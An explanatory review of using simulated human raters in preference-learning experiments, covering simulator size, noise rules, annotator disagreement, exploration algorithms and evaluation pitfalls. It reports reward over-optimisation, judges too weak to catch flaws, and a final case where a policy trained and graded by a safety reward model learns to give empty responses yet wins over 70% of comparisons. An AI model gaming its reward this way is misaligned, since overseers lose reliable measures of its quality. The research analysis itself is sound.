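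The proof relies on a contrived case, however. The person's behaviour departs sharply from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. The other main theorem rules out such cases by requiring the probability of each action to be strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters. Roughly, this means that an action that has become less attractive as a parameter increases cannot become more attractive again as it increases further. Under this condition,

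expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/m) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

where m is a positive constant that measures how strongly the logarithm of the probability curves. If m is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the divergence halves this limit, so a better model of human behaviour gives a better guarantee.

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in simple grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. They tested artificial biases and a bias derived from real people's play. Small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

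These results are encouraging for preference simulators, but they do not guarantee that an approximate simulator is good enough. The theorems concern demonstrations, and the reward models in language-model experiments are deep networks, which do not generally satisfy the log-concavity condition. The second theorem is also about how closely the assumed behaviour matches real behaviour, not the number of parameters, so by this standard a larger simulator is better only if its choices are closer to people's.

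### Supervisors from 125 million parameters to GPT-4

In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) varied the size of the labeller but kept the trained model the same. They split Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons into two parts. They trained each labeller on the human choices in one part and used it to choose the better response in each pair in the other. They then trained OPT-1.3B, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the labeller's choices.

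Both steps used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to favour the chosen responses without fitting a separate reward model. The exception was GPT-4, which was prompted to label the pairs and did not learn from the human choices. A large reward model then scored the trained policy's responses, with higher scores being better.

| Source of labels | Preparation | Average score of the trained policy |
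|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | trained on human choices | 4.84 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | trained on human choices | 4.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | trained on human choices | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | prompted | 4.52 |
| People | none | 4.63 |

Among the three labellers that learned from human choices, size made almost no difference. The 8-billion-parameter labeller was 64 times larger than the smallest one, but the resulting policy scored only 0.07 higher. When Tao and Li kept the smallest labeller and increased the policy from 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters, the score rose from 4.84 to 6.91. GPT-4's low result is weak evidence about the effect of size, because GPT-4 was also the only labeller that had not learned from this dataset's human choices.

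This is evidence that a larger labeller doesn't necessarily teach a policy something different. If the 8-billion-parameter model had learned important preferences that the smallest one hadn't, the policy's score should have improved, unless the reward model that did the scoring hadn't learned them either. Perhaps most of what a model can learn from these comparisons is fairly simple.

But the study does not settle whether simulator size matters for comparing methods. Tao and Li trained all the policies in this comparison with the same algorithm and measured how good they became. Two labellers could produce equally good policies with DPO, yet experiments using them could still give different results about whether DPO beats another algorithm, or how many labels each algorithm needs.

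### When the person is the weaker judge

The case for making the simulator larger than the learner rests on the assumption that people's preferences are too complicated for the learner to represent. But people can also be less capable than the learner they are judging. A programmer with intricate tastes in code may still approve code with a subtle security flaw that a stronger reviewer would catch. A simulator built from a larger model will often reproduce the complexity of people's preferences, but it will often also be more capable than the learner, even when the people it simulates are less capable.

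The toy example can also represent a weak judge. Suppose that r = x1 + 0.75·x2 is now the real quality of a response, and that the judge can detect only x1, while the learner can detect both x1 and x2. With enough labels, the learner will match the judge on every pair, but it will order only 79.5% of pairs correctly by real quality because it has learned from the labels to ignore x2. A researcher who measured only accuracy against the judge would see 100% and miss this error.

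*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* raises the possibility that human feedback could help a learner surpass its judges and reach superhuman ingenuity. The paper argues that this is plausible because rating an idea is easier than coming up with it. It compares this to NP-complete problems, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A sudoku, for example, is easier to check than to solve.

This argument works when a person can recognise a good response when they see it. It is much less convincing for a long proof with a hidden gap, or a business plan whose flaws will take years to appear. Because the simulator in the experiments comes from a model far larger than the learner, the experiments do not test what would happen if the judge were less capable than the learner.

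Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this reversed arrangement in 2023, calling it weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models often outperformed their supervisors. The effect was much smaller for predicting people's preferences between chatbot responses, the task that matters most here.

Tao and Li also tested learners much larger than their supervisor. Their smallest labeller, with 125 million parameters, labelled the training data for policies with up to 13 billion. At every policy size they tried, training on this labeller's labels led to a higher score than training on human labels. The largest policy scored 6.91 with the labeller's labels and 6.69 with human labels.

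They also looked at pairs on which the small labeller and the human disagreed. By their automatic measures, the labeller's choice was better in nearly half of these cases. This suggests that human labels contain many errors, and that a small model can avoid some of them after learning from other people's labels. But the automatic measures may be biased, so the human choices were not necessarily mistakes.

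An experiment with a weak judge therefore needs a separate, more reliable way to measure quality. Tao and Li used a large reward model for this. On tasks with known answers, such as programming problems with thorough tests, a researcher could check the learner's outputs directly instead. A researcher could also have a large model act as the weak judge by withholding information from it, such as the test results, and then use that information to evaluate the learner.

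Companies that train the most capable models may have no larger simulator to use. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that AlpacaFarm assumes access to a model much more powerful than the ones under study. They say this assumption may be realistic in research but will not be for developers building a state-of-the-art model, and they suggest studying the use of the same model as both simulator and learner.

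Under that suggestion, the learner might again be able to copy the simulator exactly. A company could instead experiment on a smaller learner and apply the conclusions to its largest one. It would then have to assume both that the results hold for a larger learner and that they carry over from the simulator to people.

### Varying the simulator's size

A researcher can test whether the size gap matters by fitting simulators of several sizes to the same human comparisons and repeating the experiment with each, keeping the learner and everything else the same. This requires no new human labels. For a learner with 9 billion parameters, the simulators might have 1, 9, 30 and 100 billion, so that one is smaller than the learner and one is the same size.

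Apart from size, the simulators must not differ in ways that affect the result, such as the spread of their scores. The researcher can rescale the scores so that all the simulators choose equally consistently on a common set of pairs. Repeating the experiment with a simulator from a different model family would help separate the effect of size from the effect of shared training data.

Each condition also needs several runs, because chance differences between runs could look like an effect of simulator size. Wolf and colleagues used eight random seeds for nearly all of their results. Evaluating every trained policy with all the simulators would show whether it has learned behavior they all rate highly or has only adapted to the one that supplied its labels.

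The researcher should then compare the experiment's main conclusion across simulators. Suppose the experiment finds that one algorithm needs a tenth as many labels as another. If the ratio stays close to ten for all four simulators, the size gap made little difference, and a smaller simulator would have been enough. Labels from people could still give a different ratio, because people's preferences may differ from those of all four simulators in the same way.

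If the ratio changes as the simulator grows from 1 to 30 billion parameters and then levels off, the size gap matters, but an even larger simulator would probably add little. The result is hardest to interpret if the ratio is still changing at 100 billion parameters, because nobody knows what size of simulator would correspond to a person. The researcher would then have no good basis for predicting the ratio with human labels.

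## Adding human-like noise and disagreement

Two people who compare the same responses often disagree, and one person may answer differently on another day. To make a simulator equally inconsistent, an experimenter has to pick a rule for turning its scores into choices. This rule affects how fast a learner learns and whether training eventually goes wrong, even if the scores stay the same.

### Four choice rules

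The simplest rule always picks the response with the higher score. A gap of 0.01 then produces the same answer as a gap of 10, and the simulator's answers are always consistent with each other. A second rule samples from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which makes answers nearly random for close pairs and almost certain for clear ones. A third flips a fixed share of answers regardless of the pair, to imitate raters' accidental errors. A fourth draws each answer from a pool of simulated annotators with different preferences. Researchers can combine these rules.

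Suppose a simulator prefers response A with probability p, and the researcher flips 25% of its answers. The final answer is A if the simulator chose A and the answer was left alone, or if it chose B and the flip changed it. The new probability is

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

The response that was ahead stays ahead by half the margin, so a 90% preference becomes 70%, a 60% preference becomes 55%, and an even split stays even. The table shows how often a simulator would choose the higher-scoring response under different rules.

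| Choice rule | Score gap 0.3 | Score gap 1 | Score gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the higher score | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always pick the higher score, then flip 25% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Bradley–Terry | 57% | 73% | 95% |
| Bradley–Terry, then flip 25% | 54% | 62% | 73% |

Halving the margin in a close pair roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to determine which option is preferred, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels.

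Flipped labels also don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula that the learner uses. Suppose that before flipping, the simulator always prefers A to B and B to C. Flipping 25% of the labels gives each of these preferences odds of 3 to 1. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds, so the learner would predict that A beats C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, but the simulator picks A only 75% of the time.

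### Scripted mistakes

A program can imitate more specific human failings too. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for systems that learn physical tasks, such as walking or pressing a button, from choices between clips of behaviour. They began with a simulated teacher that always prefers the clip with more reward, and then added one flaw at a time:

- A noisy teacher samples its answer from the Bradley–Terry formula.
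- A careless teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- A short-sighted teacher pays more attention to the end of a clip. Each step back from the end multiplies the weight by 0.9, so a moment ten steps earlier counts 35% as much as the last one.
- A teacher that skips questions gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward.
- A teacher that allows ties calls two clips equally good if their rewards are close, and the learner then trains towards a probability of 50%.

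The careless teacher is wrong 10% of the time, twice the error rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which produces errors only 5% of the time because half of the random answers are right.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, with ten runs for each teacher. Both learned fairly efficiently from the perfect teacher and from those that skipped questions or declared ties, but they often did badly with the noisy and careless teachers. On the harder task of making a four-legged robot walk, the teachers that skipped questions or declared ties worked better than the perfect teacher, which answered every question. Perhaps forcing a choice between two nearly identical clips teaches the learner a distinction that hardly matters. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a standard remedy for wrong labels that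 trains the model to be slightly less than fully certain, but it didn't help.

These scripts help show which kinds of error an algorithm can tolerate, but they are less useful for predicting how it will do with people, because the researchers chose the error rates and thresholds without fitting them to human answers. The noisy teacher's error rate also depends on the units of the reward, just as a fitted simulator's does on the scale of its scores.

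### What a repeat rate of 62% implies

In experiments with language models, the amount of noise usually depends on scores fitted to human choices. When the Gemini Pro simulator in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* labels the same query twice, the two labels match with an average probability of about 0.62.

This figure limits how well any learner can predict the labels, just as agreement between people limits a judge's accuracy. If p is the probability that the simulator prefers the first response, the earlier formula for agreement can be rewritten as

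p² + (1 − p)² = 0.5 + 2(p − 0.5)²

For this to average 0.62, the average of (p − 0.5)² must be 0.06. The square root of 0.06 is 0.245, so p is typically about 0.245 away from 0.5, which is a preference of roughly 74.5% to 25.5%.

The average distance cannot exceed 0.245, so no learner can predict more than about 74.5% of single labels on those queries.

The true ceiling is lower, because the repeat probability varied between queries, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Together with the average of 0.62, this puts the average distance between about 0.16 and 0.22, and the ceiling between 66% and 72%. A learner that levels off at 70% may therefore have nothing left to learn. (The ceiling applies only to predicting individual labels. A learner that knew the scores could still tell which response had the higher score in every pair.)

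Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute most of this randomness to differences between raters, because they think a single rater is unlikely to answer the same question inconsistently. They conclude that training on the simulator's labels is like optimising for the preferences of a pool of raters. But the simulator has no separate raters. It draws each new label from the same two scores, so the labels would look the same if they came from one very inconsistent rater.

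### AlpacaFarm's noisy annotators

Dubois and colleagues compared different amounts of noise with human labels. Their simulator, AlpacaFarm, is a pool of 13 annotators made by prompting OpenAI models. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an older model. The prompts differ in format, worked examples and how many pairs the model judges at once. One GPT-4 annotator has instructions to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones. The researchers also set the sampling temperature high, which makes a model's answers more random. Most of the variation between annotators still came from which model they used.

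For training, the researchers also flip 25% of the labels to imitate a single annotator's inconsistency. They do this by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses. Half of the tosses match the original label, so 25% of the labels flip, and the researchers pay for only half as many model judgements. They don't flip labels for evaluation, because flips move every win rate towards 50% without changing their order.

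To measure variance, they checked how often one annotation disagreed with the majority of three others. Random annotations would disagree at a rate of 0.5. They also looked for over-optimisation, which happens when a policy keeps scoring higher on the learner's reward model but gets no better, or gets worse, by the standard that matters.

| Source of labels | Variance | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
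| People | 0.35 | yes |
| 13 annotators with 25% flips | 0.43 | yes |
| 13 annotators without flips | 0.26 | no |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | no |

The main experiment compared labels from people, the noisy pool and the single GPT-4 prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels and used it for PPO, best-of-N selection and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a policy on its own best-of-N responses. As optimisation continued, win rates rose and then fell with labels from people and the noisy pool, but did not fall with labels from the single prompt. A researcher relying on the single prompt would therefore have concluded that developers can safely optimise for much longer than they can with human labels.

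This is probably because contradictory labels make the reward model less accurate. Best-of-N selection with a large N then picks responses that score highly only because of the reward model's errors.

The researchers tested the flips and the pool separately, using best-of-N selection, to see which source of variation caused over-optimisation. Adding flips to the single GPT-4 prompt seemed to be enough to cause it, and adding them to the pool caused the most. Without flips, win rates kept rising even with all 13 annotators, so random noise mattered more than the variety of prompts and models.

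This is good evidence that a simulator with too little noise can mislead, but weaker evidence that AlpacaFarm's noise is like people's. The researchers tried flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation. Since they tuned the simulator to show this effect, the effect isn't independent evidence that the noise is realistic. The resulting variance, 0.43, is also about halfway between that of people and that of coin tosses.

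A lower flip rate would have brought the variance closer to the human figure, but at 17.5% the over-optimisation did not appear. Human labels caused over-optimisation with less noise than the simulator needed. This may be because people's errors, unlike random flips, are not spread evenly over all pairs and so do more damage to the reward model.

### Realistic labels can train a worse model

Dubois and colleagues also measured how this noise affects the quality of the trained model. They asked people to compare responses from several policies with responses from Davinci003. All the policies started from the same fine-tuned LLaMA 7B model.

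| Policy | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO on labels from the noisy pool | 43% |
| PPO on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| PPO on human labels | 55% |

Simulated judges put the win rate at 47% for PPO trained on the noisy pool's labels and 37% for the starting model. Human judges saw no improvement from this training.

The researchers describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. They recommend the noisy pool for comparing training methods, where it ranked the methods much as human labels did, and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use.

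However, noise can't explain all the differences. People were much less consistent than the GPT-4 prompt, yet their labels produced the best policy. Random errors in their labels may have largely cancelled out, but any consistent differences between GPT-4's preferences and people's would not have.

Flips can also change which training settings work. PPO penalizes moving too far from the starting policy, and the researchers settled on a penalty ten times as large for human labels as for simulated ones. They explain that the suitable range depends on the scale of the learned rewards. Flips probably compress that scale. If 25% of answers are flipped, no response can beat another more than 75% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of only 1.1.

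### When people disagree for a reason

People often disagree because they want different things, and they will disagree in the same way if asked again. Random flips don't reproduce this pattern, because they model every disagreement as an accident. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study disagreements caused by "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input.

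In one example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grant care about it a great deal. Preference learning follows the majority's preference, so the chatbot mentions the grant less often.

For example, suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 points. The average effect is −0.8 + 4 = 3.2 points, so mentioning it is better on average. A simulator that applied Bradley–Terry noise to this average would favour mentioning the grant 96% of the time, but the users themselves would favour it only 20% of the time.

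A simulator fitted to these people's choices would reproduce the 20% by giving the grant response a lower score, as if everyone mildly disliked it and sometimes chose it by accident. If an experiment used this score as the ground truth, removing the information would count as an improvement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out which ranking a reward model learns from a divided population. They assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. The learned scores then rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating the other responses:

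Borda count of A = average over all responses B of P(A over B)

A 25% flip changes every probability from p to 0.25 + 0.5p, which moves all the Borda counts towards one half but doesn't change their order. The researchers also prove that if each response's value varies independently and in the same way, the learned order matches the order of average values, except for an unusual kind of distribution. Simulators usually add noise that preserves the order in this way. The Pell Grant case violates the proof's condition because disagreement about the grant is much larger than disagreement about other topics and depends on who is answering.

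With three responses, even the fitted percentages can be wrong. Suppose a third of people rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The single set of scores that best fits these choices rates all three responses equally, so a simulator using it would pick each response in a pair 50% of the time.

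Stable disagreement also makes repeated labels from the same person less useful. Suppose 70% of people prefer A. The majority among five different people will favour A about 84% of the time. If one person with a stable preference answers five times, all five answers will be the same, so the majority will favour A only 70% of the time. A simulator that draws every answer independently gives 84% in both cases. It would therefore overstate how much a company gains by collecting more labels from a few regular raters.

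Disagreement may come from the instructions as well as the raters. Anthropic asked raters to choose the more helpful reply for its helpfulness dataset and the more harmless reply for its harmlessness dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward models to each dataset and to both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model fitted to helpfulness scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time, the one fitted to harmlessness 4%, and the combined one 25%. The Gemini Pro simulator learned from the same two datasets. Its designers attribute its uncertainty to differences between raters, but some of it may come from the conflicting instructions.

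To detect this problem, the researchers propose a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. They then calculate how much of the total variation in scores comes from differences between the responses. In one version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but only 0.53 for the combined data. Anyone building a simulator could run the same check on the human data before choosing a noise rule.

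### Mistakes that depend on the question

A rater who misses a subtle error in a long proof is also making a mistake, but one that a fixed flip rate describes badly. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models such mistakes as a lack of attention. The log-odds of choosing one response over another are

η + β × (difference in value)

Here β is how much attention the rater gives to the relevant difference, and η is a bias unrelated to value, such as a habit of choosing the first response. Raters can split 50–50 because the responses are equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that nobody notices, so β is close to zero. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small difference in value.

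Independent flips leave some information in every label, so enough labels will reveal the better response, but no number of labels will if attention is zero. Xing shows that when attention (β) is low but above zero, the minimum number of labels needed to identify the better response grows roughly as 1/β², so halving attention requires about four times as many.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people judge every pair correctly. In Xing's example, A is better than B, and B is better than C. The difference between B and C is easy to see, but A's differences from both are subtle. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, A's average win rate is 60%, while B's is (40 + 88)/2 = 64%. A Bradley–Terry reward model therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B.

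Real votes show a slight pattern of this kind. Xing analysed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models and measured how much of the variation in preferences was cyclic, meaning that no single set of scores could reproduce it. The share was 4.2%, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008), though the evidence weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. Combining votes from different people and prompts could also create the cycles, so they do not prove that limited attention is the cause. Using a single score per model lost only about 0.003 bits per vote, so this simplification seems to lose little, at least for ranking whole models.

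Raters can also differ in how reliably they notice a difference. In another dataset that Xing analysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slope of each person's choices, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. With no other bias, the least sensitive person would choose correctly 61% of the time when the bars differed by one step, and the most sensitive 94%. Judging bars is much simpler than judging essays, but a simulator that gives every rater the same noise level can leave out large differences between raters.

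### Simulating individual raters

A more realistic simulator could give each rater their own lasting preferences, biases and level of attention. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a paper on a method for testing language models as annotators, does a simple version of this for labelling tasks. In its basic simulation, every annotator makes the same kinds of error. A more realistic one gives each annotator a personal tendency towards certain wrong labels, and another adds a bias that several annotators share. The simulations also vary how many items each annotator labels. For example, six labels for each of 200 items might come from six annotators who label everything or from 1,200 who label one item each.

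The group of people a simulator imitates can also matter. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared language-model judges with different pools of human annotators and found that the pools disagreed substantially on individual items, though this disagreement may not show up in rankings of a small number of systems.

For some experiments, the simulator only needs to match the share of people who prefer each option in a pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tunes model judges to predict this share, on the grounds that much disagreement is a reproducible result of different values and standards. With such a judge, the simulator could vary the amount of disagreement by pair instead of using a fixed flip rate. The predicted shares would not show which answers came from the same person, so they could not be used to test a system that learns individual users' preferences.

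Prompting a model to play different people may not supply that missing information. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that language models' judgements show less disagreement than people's, and that evidence is mixed on whether adding demographic information helps.

Training on one person's past answers is more direct, but has had uneven results. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes models trained to reproduce the labels and explanations of particular annotators. A separate language model was then given each imitation, along with four people's real answers to the same item, and had to pick the person being imitated. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it did only moderately better than the 25% expected from guessing, even with strong imitations, partly because the four people often cited the same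 evidence. On a second dataset, annotators' habits of scoring and explaining were easier to recognise.

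## Training and scoring a learner against the simulator

In both DeepMind experiments, the simulated human answers the learner's questions in the learning loop and grades the result in the assessment loop. In each experiment, a better algorithm reportedly needs about a tenth as many labels, but the same simulator produces both the labels and the grades.

### The learning loop and the assessment loop

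In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, each round of learning starts with 32 prompts. Gemini Nano writes 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and the learner picks two of them to send to the simulator. The simulator returns one bit per pair, indicating which response is preferred. The learner adds the 32 answers to a store of the latest 3,200, then updates its reward model on random samples from the store.

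The evaluation uses 2,048 prompts held out from training. For each prompt, Nano writes one ordinary response, and the learner submits the one of 100 other Nano responses that its reward model scores highest. The simulator now returns the probability that it would choose the learner's response, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Nano never changes, so the win rate measures only how well the learner picks among Nano's responses.

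Asghari and colleagues kept this layout but also trained the policy. Each round used 64 prompts with 16 candidates each. To assess the trained policy, they had it and the original Gemma model each generate one response to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, always taking the most likely next token (a word or part of one).

A short calculation shows how much precision the simulator gains by grading with probabilities instead of sampled choices. Suppose that the probabilities average one half and typically lie 0.245 away from it, the spread implied by the 2024 simulator's repeat rate. The standard error over 1,000 prompts is then

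0.245 / √1,000 = 0.0077, or about 0.8 percentage points

A sampled choice counts as 0 or 1, so it always lies 0.5 from one half, and the standard error doubles:

0.5 / √1,000 = 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points

With sampled choices, bringing the error back down to 0.8 points would take about 4,200 prompts. A human grader normally gives only a choice, so a human check of the same precision needs roughly four times as many judgements. Neither figure accounts for random differences between training runs. The 2024 results are averages over five runs.

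### Choosing which pairs to ask about

The 2024 experiment compared four ways of picking the two responses:

- Passive exploration, the usual practice, takes two responses from the language model at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses that the current reward model scores highly. A candidate's chance of selection is proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. Low temperatures, which nearly always select from the top, worked best.
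- Infomax uses an ensemble of ten reward models. Each network predicts how likely one response is to beat another, and infomax picks the pair on which these predictions vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one network at random and takes the response that it scores highest, then draws again for the second response. If the two draws give the same response, it redraws the second up to 30 times before settling for a random one.

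Infomax can waste labels on pairs of bad responses. If the networks agree on the best responses but disagree about which of two bad ones is worse, infomax may select the bad pair for labeling. Double Thompson sampling won't, because no network ranks either response first. The researchers suggest this is why infomax fell far behind later in the experiment after doing very well early on.

Double Thompson sampling performed best overall. It matched the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000 queries, using about a tenth as many. It also did much better than Boltzmann exploration, the best method the researchers found that used a single reward model.

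The ensemble's disagreement was also tested as a measure of uncertainty. The ensemble and a single reward model predicted the simulator's preferences about equally well on single queries, but the ensemble did much better at jointly predicting the answers to repeated queries. If a learner thinks the simulator is equally likely to pick A 90% of the time or 10% of the time, its best prediction for one answer is 50%, but it should expect two answers to the same query to match 82% of the time. A learner that believed the true probability was 50% would expect a match only half the time.

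The saving in queries depends on where along the curves you measure it. All the win rates levelled off as queries accumulated, and on a nearly flat curve a small error in the win rate causes a large error in the estimated number of queries. If passive exploration gained only half a point between 15,000 and 30,000 queries, an error of half a point could turn a tenfold saving into a fivefold one.

### Updating the policy during learning

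Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms that differ in how often they update the models:

- Offline RLHF, the conventional approach, collects all its labels on responses from the original policy before training.
- Periodic RLHF repeats this process every 25,600 choices, using the latest policy to write the new responses.
- Online RLHF adjusts both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices.
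- Information-directed exploration adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to online RLHF and asks about the pair on which their predictions vary most, as infomax does.

In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the learner would learn almost nothing from a label on that pair. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

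Earlier online algorithms tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the training signal. If the reward model predicts that a response beats its rival with probability p, the signal for that response is

p − 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small positive number that they call an affirmative nudge. Suppose ε is 0.05. A response with a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.25 and its rival gets −0.15, so training raises the probability of the better response more strongly than it lowers that of the worse one.

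Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF with 200,000. This tenfold saving reflects all the differences between the two algorithms. Part of it comes from collecting labels on fresh responses, since periodic and online RLHF also did much better than offline RLHF. The tenfold saving in the 2024 experiment measures only the effect of asking better questions, because the policy never changed.

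The best 2026 algorithm selects pairs using the method that lost to double Thompson sampling in 2024, which is a little surprising. One possible explanation is that an improving policy stops writing bad responses, so fewer labels go to pairs that don't matter. The 2026 paper reports no comparison with double Thompson sampling.

Online learning would also be harder to run with people, because each round must finish before the next can start, whereas a company can collect offline labels all at the same time. At 64 choices per round, 20,000 choices take about 313 rounds. A simulator completes each round almost instantly, but if human raters needed an hour per round, the experiment would take 13 days of round-the-clock work.

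### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million choices with their best algorithm would match one billion offline choices. They fit each algorithm's win rate after n choices with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here a is the number of choices at which the curve passes 50%, and b determines how fast the win rate approaches 100%. Ten times as many choices reduce the distance to 100% by about a fifth if b is 0.1, and by more than a third if b is 0.2.

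The two headline results show how different the values of b must be. (The calculations from here to the end of the table are not in the paper.) Between 20,000 and one million choices, the efficient algorithm's labels increase 50-fold. The matching number of offline labels rises from 200,000 to one billion, which is 5,000-fold. On curves of this form, the ratio of the two exponents is

log 5,000 / log 50 ≈ 2.2

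The projected saving depends heavily on this ratio:

saving at one million choices = 10 × 50^(ratio − 1)

| Ratio of exponents | Projected saving at one million choices |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10-fold |
| 1.4 | about 50-fold |
| 1.8 | about 230-fold |
| 2.18 | about 1,000-fold |
| 2.6 | about 5,200-fold |

A small error in the fitted curves could move the ratio from 2.18 to 1.8. Suppose offline RLHF has a win rate of 70% after 20,000 choices. If its b is 0.10, its win rate after 200,000 choices will be 76.2%. If its b is 0.12, which would lower the ratio to about 1.8, the win rate will be 77.2%. This one-point difference is barely larger than the 0.8-point standard error of a single measurement. A fit to many points is more reliable than a single measurement, but the paper's text gives neither the fitted values nor a margin of error.

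The projection also goes far beyond the data. The training set has 200,000 prompts, so the experiment could collect at most 200,000 choices with one choice per prompt. One million choices is five times that limit, and one billion is 5,000 times.

Another weakness is that the curve's shape assumes every algorithm's win rate eventually approaches 100%. That would require the simulator to be almost certain to choose the trained policy's response on nearly every prompt. If the original Gemma already answers the water question with the right word, no response can be much better, so the real curves must level off below 100%. The saving will shrink if the efficient algorithm levels off first. If offline RLHF levels off at a lower win rate, no number of offline labels will match the efficient algorithm, and the saving will become infinite. A thousandfold saving is possible, but the data give little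 reason to prefer that estimate to a few hundredfold.

### Tests by other groups

Other researchers have had less success with choosing informative pairs. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had a large language model label pairs selected by several methods, including infomax and double Thompson sampling. They used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and tested it on benchmarks for mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and chat. They also trained a separate reward model on each set of labels.

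| How the pairs were selected | Average benchmark gain after DPO | Gain in reward model score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |

The researchers count a difference of at least 0.008 in the first column or 0.02 in the second as significant. By this standard, random selection beat both older methods when training with DPO and did about as well as infomax when training a reward model. Double Thompson sampling often paired two strong responses, and the researchers argue that DPO learns more from a clear difference in quality. Their own method, in the last row, pairs a response that may be the best with one that may be the worst.

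This result doesn't directly contradict the DeepMind experiments. Its candidate responses came from 30 different models instead of the learner, and DPO trained the policy on the labelled pairs themselves. Asghari and colleagues use labels on uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then train the policy partly on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, so their algorithm may benefit from both kinds of pair.

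In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a version of APL, the method whose ranking changed with the simulator in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*. They trained policies of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO. When GPT-5 labelled the pairs and graded the results, random selection reached a win rate of 54.7% and APL 49.0%. APL beat random selection in some other combinations of policy and judge, but not consistently, and each of its rounds took about 20 times as long. Since APL doesn't use an ensemble of reward models, the result is weaker evidence about double Thompson sampling.

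### One simulator in every role

Asghari and colleagues chose their settings using 1,000 test prompts and measured the final win rates on another 1,000. During offline training, they saved the policy every 160 batches and kept the version with the highest win rate on the test prompts. Separate prompts for the final measurement prevent a lucky result on the first set from inflating the reported win rate. But they don't correct for the simulator's quirks, because the same simulator scores both sets. The 2024 team also tuned its algorithms to perform well under the simulator that supplied the labels.

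Neither paper reports checking its result with people.

A toy example shows how this could put two algorithms in the wrong order. Suppose that the simulator's score is the sum of real quality and some quirk, such as a taste for bullet points. Compared with the original policy, algorithm A raises quality by 0.5 and the quirk by 0.5, while algorithm B raises quality by 0.7 and the quirk by 0.1. The Bradley–Terry formula gives these win rates:

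| | Graded by the simulator | Graded on quality alone |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 73% | 62% |
| Algorithm B | 69% | 67% |

An experimenter with only the simulator would choose A, although B makes the responses better. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point about human feedback, that if training and evaluation use the same signal, their failures will be correlated.

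In an extreme case, Oh and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on labels from Beaver, a reward model designed to score safety, and also used Beaver to grade it. At the start, the model's responses averaged 206 characters. After 500 training steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. An empty response is harmless, so it can score well on safety. Reading the responses would have revealed the problem, as would testing the model on ordinary benchmarks, which Oh and colleagues recommend.

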